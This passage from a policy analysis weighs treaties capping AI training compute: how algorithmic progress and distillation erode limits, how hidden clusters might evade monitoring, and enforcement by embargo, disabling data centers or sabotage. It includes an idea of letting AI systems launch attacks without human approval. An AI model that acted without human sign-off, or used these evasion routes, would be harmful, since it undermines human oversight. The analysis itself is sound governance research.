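The next table applies these rates to the 10^26 FLOP run. The last column shows how long it would be before 16 chips could do the equivalent of that run within a year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | 10,000 chips, after one year | 10,000 chips, after two years | Until 16 chips are enough |
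|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 116 days | 58 days | 8.6 years |
| 3-fold | 77 days | 26 days | 5.4 years |
| 10-fold | 23 days | 2.3 days | 2.6 years |
| 20-fold | 12 days | 14 hours | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 4 days | 90 minutes | 1.5 years |

A rate that cuts 230 days to 90 minutes within two years probably could not last. But at any rate above about threefold, a treaty's fixed limits stop working within a few years.

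Unlike the low figures, the high ones also measure catching up, meaning how little compute a developer needs to match an ability that some model already has. That includes gains from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, called the teacher. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities for about 3 percent of the training compute. A secret project could use distillation to match the best lawful model, but it would have no teacher for abilities beyond that. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* considered its estimate too high and threefold too low, partly because the threefold figure leaves out distillation and post-training. For a treaty meant to stop anyone from going past today's models, the slower rates are probably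 the better guide.

A cap on compute might itself slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured improvement came from scaling up compute rather than from a steady supply of new ideas. Some methods help large runs more than small ones. By Epoch AI's account of the experiments, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds, a small hidden cluster would gain less from published research than a large declared one. But the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from there to 10^23.

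Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the threefold rate. A treaty organization could plan for a steady trend but would have little warning of a jump.

Tadepalli asks whether AI systems doing AI research could make progress accelerate on its own if the stock of chips and the number of human researchers stayed fixed. In his model, this requires AI both to take over new research tasks and to get more work out of each chip quickly enough. Each condition has a rate of return that must exceed 1. He estimates 3.45 for the takeover of tasks and 1.07 for work per chip, with ranges wide enough that either could fail. The acceleration sustains itself in 49 percent of his simulations. The model leaves out researchers' need for compute to run experiments, which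 could slow progress. Even so, anyone who wants to prevent an intelligence explosion could not rely on a chip freeze that let companies use their chips as they liked.

### Keeping a limit from going out of date

The obvious remedy is to lower the limit as algorithms improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a panel of experts revise it regularly. The panel would run a broad set of ability tests and cut the limit whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than before. The proposal includes a large safety margin because such tests are imprecise. The panel could test only the models that developers showed it, so it would miss a better method used only in a secret project.

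The limit also could not be lowered for long. At a threefold rate, MIRI's allowance of 16 unmonitored chips would have to fall to five after one year and to one after two. At a tenfold rate, it would fall to one within a year. After that, the rule would cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft, suggests that internet providers could look for the data traffic of a training run spread over many small sites, though a competent adversary might disguise it.

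MIRI's main remedy is therefore to restrict the research. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence agencies. Inspectors at permitted training runs would look for unfamiliar methods as evidence of forbidden work. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Barnett thinks this would make it hard to recruit top researchers into a secret program without anyone noticing. But researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and a government that keeps inspectors out of its military data centers would probably keep them out of classified research too. Barnett also warns that restrictions on people would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research.

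Barnett describes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, whereas a government that refuses inspections can change its mind. This is a reason to restrict research early, before a treaty on chips is ready, even though breaches would be hard to detect.

The remaining remedy is to achieve a deal's purpose before its limits fail. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that this should happen within a decade or two, because agreements break down, hidden projects advance, and academic hardware may eventually be enough to train a dangerous AI. Plan A accordingly aims for 2040, though it lets the pause continue if researchers have not learned to make more powerful systems safe. MIRI's draft has no target date and would lift the restrictions when conditions are right, for example when there is a years-long record of solving safety problems and a globally monitored project to build the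 next systems.

In the repeated game described for oil quotas, members comply because cheating would cost them future profits. A known end date for the cap shortens that future and gives each government a reason to prepare for the race that follows, or to leave just before its rival. Ending the cap when certain conditions are met would avoid this problem, but the two governments would have to agree on when that had happened, and the one that was ahead might be satisfied sooner.

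### Resuming the race

A government that discovers a breach could leave the agreement and build up its own computing capacity. If the agreement had capped the number of chips, building would be slow. Britain and the United States were late to rearm after Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty. If the agreement had restricted only how chips are used, as MIRI's draft and Plan A do, the chips would already be in place and training could restart at once.

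Resuming the race hurts the members who complied as well as the one that cheated, as a Saudi price war does, and it brings back the danger the agreement was meant to prevent. That danger grows the longer an agreement lets chips accumulate. Forethought calculates that under Plan A the world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The plan's designers estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

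### Cutting off supplies

A ban on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to the cheat would not stop a 230-day run on chips already installed, but it would prevent a larger build-up over the following years, as long as a few suppliers still dominated the industry. Cutting off rented computing would work much faster, since a cloud company can close an account in minutes, but a government hiding a forbidden run is unlikely to use a rival's computers.

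This answer is also lopsided because the United States and its allies control most of the supply. They could use it against China, but China would have no equivalent answer to an American breach. Carrying out the threat would spur China to make its own chips, so the threat is most useful before a deal, when Goldstein and Salib want Washington to use it as leverage.

### Disabling declared data centers

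Plan A would let each government destroy the other's newer data centers. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, describes two methods in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Chips could stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival country. Or each country could put its new data centers in a third country, such as Mongolia for the United States and Canada for China, where the rival could seize them without attacking the owner's home territory. Withholding a code should work almost immediately, while seizing a building could take days.

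Forethought warns that responding within days may be too slow. A cheating country could disable the shutdown mechanism in advance, send troops to defend its data centers, and copy the new model elsewhere before losing them. The locations may also be politically unrealistic. A reader quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centers in Canada, especially on the grounds that it is a soft target.

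Forethought worries most that a government able to punish a breach would choose not to. Nuclear deterrence works because a state that strikes first expects retaliation, but under Plan A the state that punishes a breach is the one that expects it. If the United States cheated in 2040 and China shut down the American data centers, China would lose its own in return. Its compute would fall from about half the American level to a tenth, because both countries would be left with older chips stored in the old proportions. To prevent quick rebuilding, both would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. China might well prefer to race, despite the risk of losing.

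Kokotajlo replies that the losses should be enormous, so that governments accept them only to prevent something they fear more. He expects them to use tariffs and other ordinary pressure for lesser disputes. He also relies on public logs of research computing, which would let rival companies and governments see dangerous work as it happened. The logs make an early warning more likely, but a leader unsure how dangerous the work was would still hesitate. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the attack without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but also any chance for a person to catch a false alarm.

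A hidden cluster would not depend on a code that could be withheld. Disabling declared data centers could punish the breach but would not stop the training run on the hidden cluster.

### Sabotage and attack

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a world in which states would preventively sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It needs no treaty, and it is the only one of the four answers that could directly stop a training run at a hidden site. Hackers or missiles could do this within hours if the attacker knew where the site was.

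The main difficulty is finding the target. Plan A describes a hypothetical Chinese project hidden underneath a hydroelectric power station, where it would be hard to detect or hit. An attack can also leave the attacker knowing less than before, as in Iran, where inspectors still cannot account for the enriched uranium after the 2025 bombing. Unlike Iran, the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Barnett points out that a war between them would make even basic diplomacy on AI impossible and increase the pressure on both to build more dangerous systems.

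Leaders may therefore be unwilling to carry out the threat, which would weaken it as a deterrent. Barnett thinks leaders worried enough to restrain their own companies would probably be worried enough to enforce the agreement. That is plausible for the leaders who sign it, but less so for their successors.

### Would a hidden project fall behind?

Plan A also answers the problem of time by arguing that a small hidden project would not get far. Alexander reports its calculation that a state using the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors missed would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. The delay comes from the research that has to be done before the training run, which also takes compute. The run itself could be short. Plan A's example assumes a secret project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which could do a run of 10^26 FLOP in five days.

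A rough check supports them. In their scenario the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and AI research uses roughly half of them, so the secret project has about 1/200 of the world's research compute. If research runs five times as fast with ten times the compute, as the designers estimate, the project would work at about one fortieth of the speed. Parrack's figures, in which 3.5 times the compute makes research 1.9 times as fast, give about one fifteenth. Without outside help, the project would need 15 to 40 years to do what the AI companies together would have done in a year. If the companies had been a month from finishing the work when the deal began, the project would need 15 to 40 months.

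Kokotajlo argues that anyone who thinks a hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years on so little compute should expect today's companies, which have far more, to get there within months. The people most afraid of hidden projects therefore have the most reason to want a deal soon. This is a good argument for some agreement, but it does not show that the agreement would hold.

The hidden project would probably benefit from other developers' work, because Plan A makes companies publish their research and Forethought expects software improvements to leak in any case. To limit this, Forethought suggests favoring methods that work only at large scale and tailoring software to hardware that a secret project would lack. When a reader asked about a hidden team that discovered a radically better design, one of Plan A's designers answered, in the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions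 to Plan A*, that big jumps that work with very little compute have been rare and that nothing about Plan A should make them more common.

A cheat's lag is also reassuring only if the declared projects keep improving. Under Plan A they improve until the mid-2030s, so a cheat has to catch up with projects that are still advancing. Under MIRI's draft the most capable lawful models would stay roughly where they were, so a hidden project would eventually catch up with them and then pass them. Scher and colleagues therefore care about the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. If they are right that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, the hidden project's initial lag would not make its success any less dangerous.
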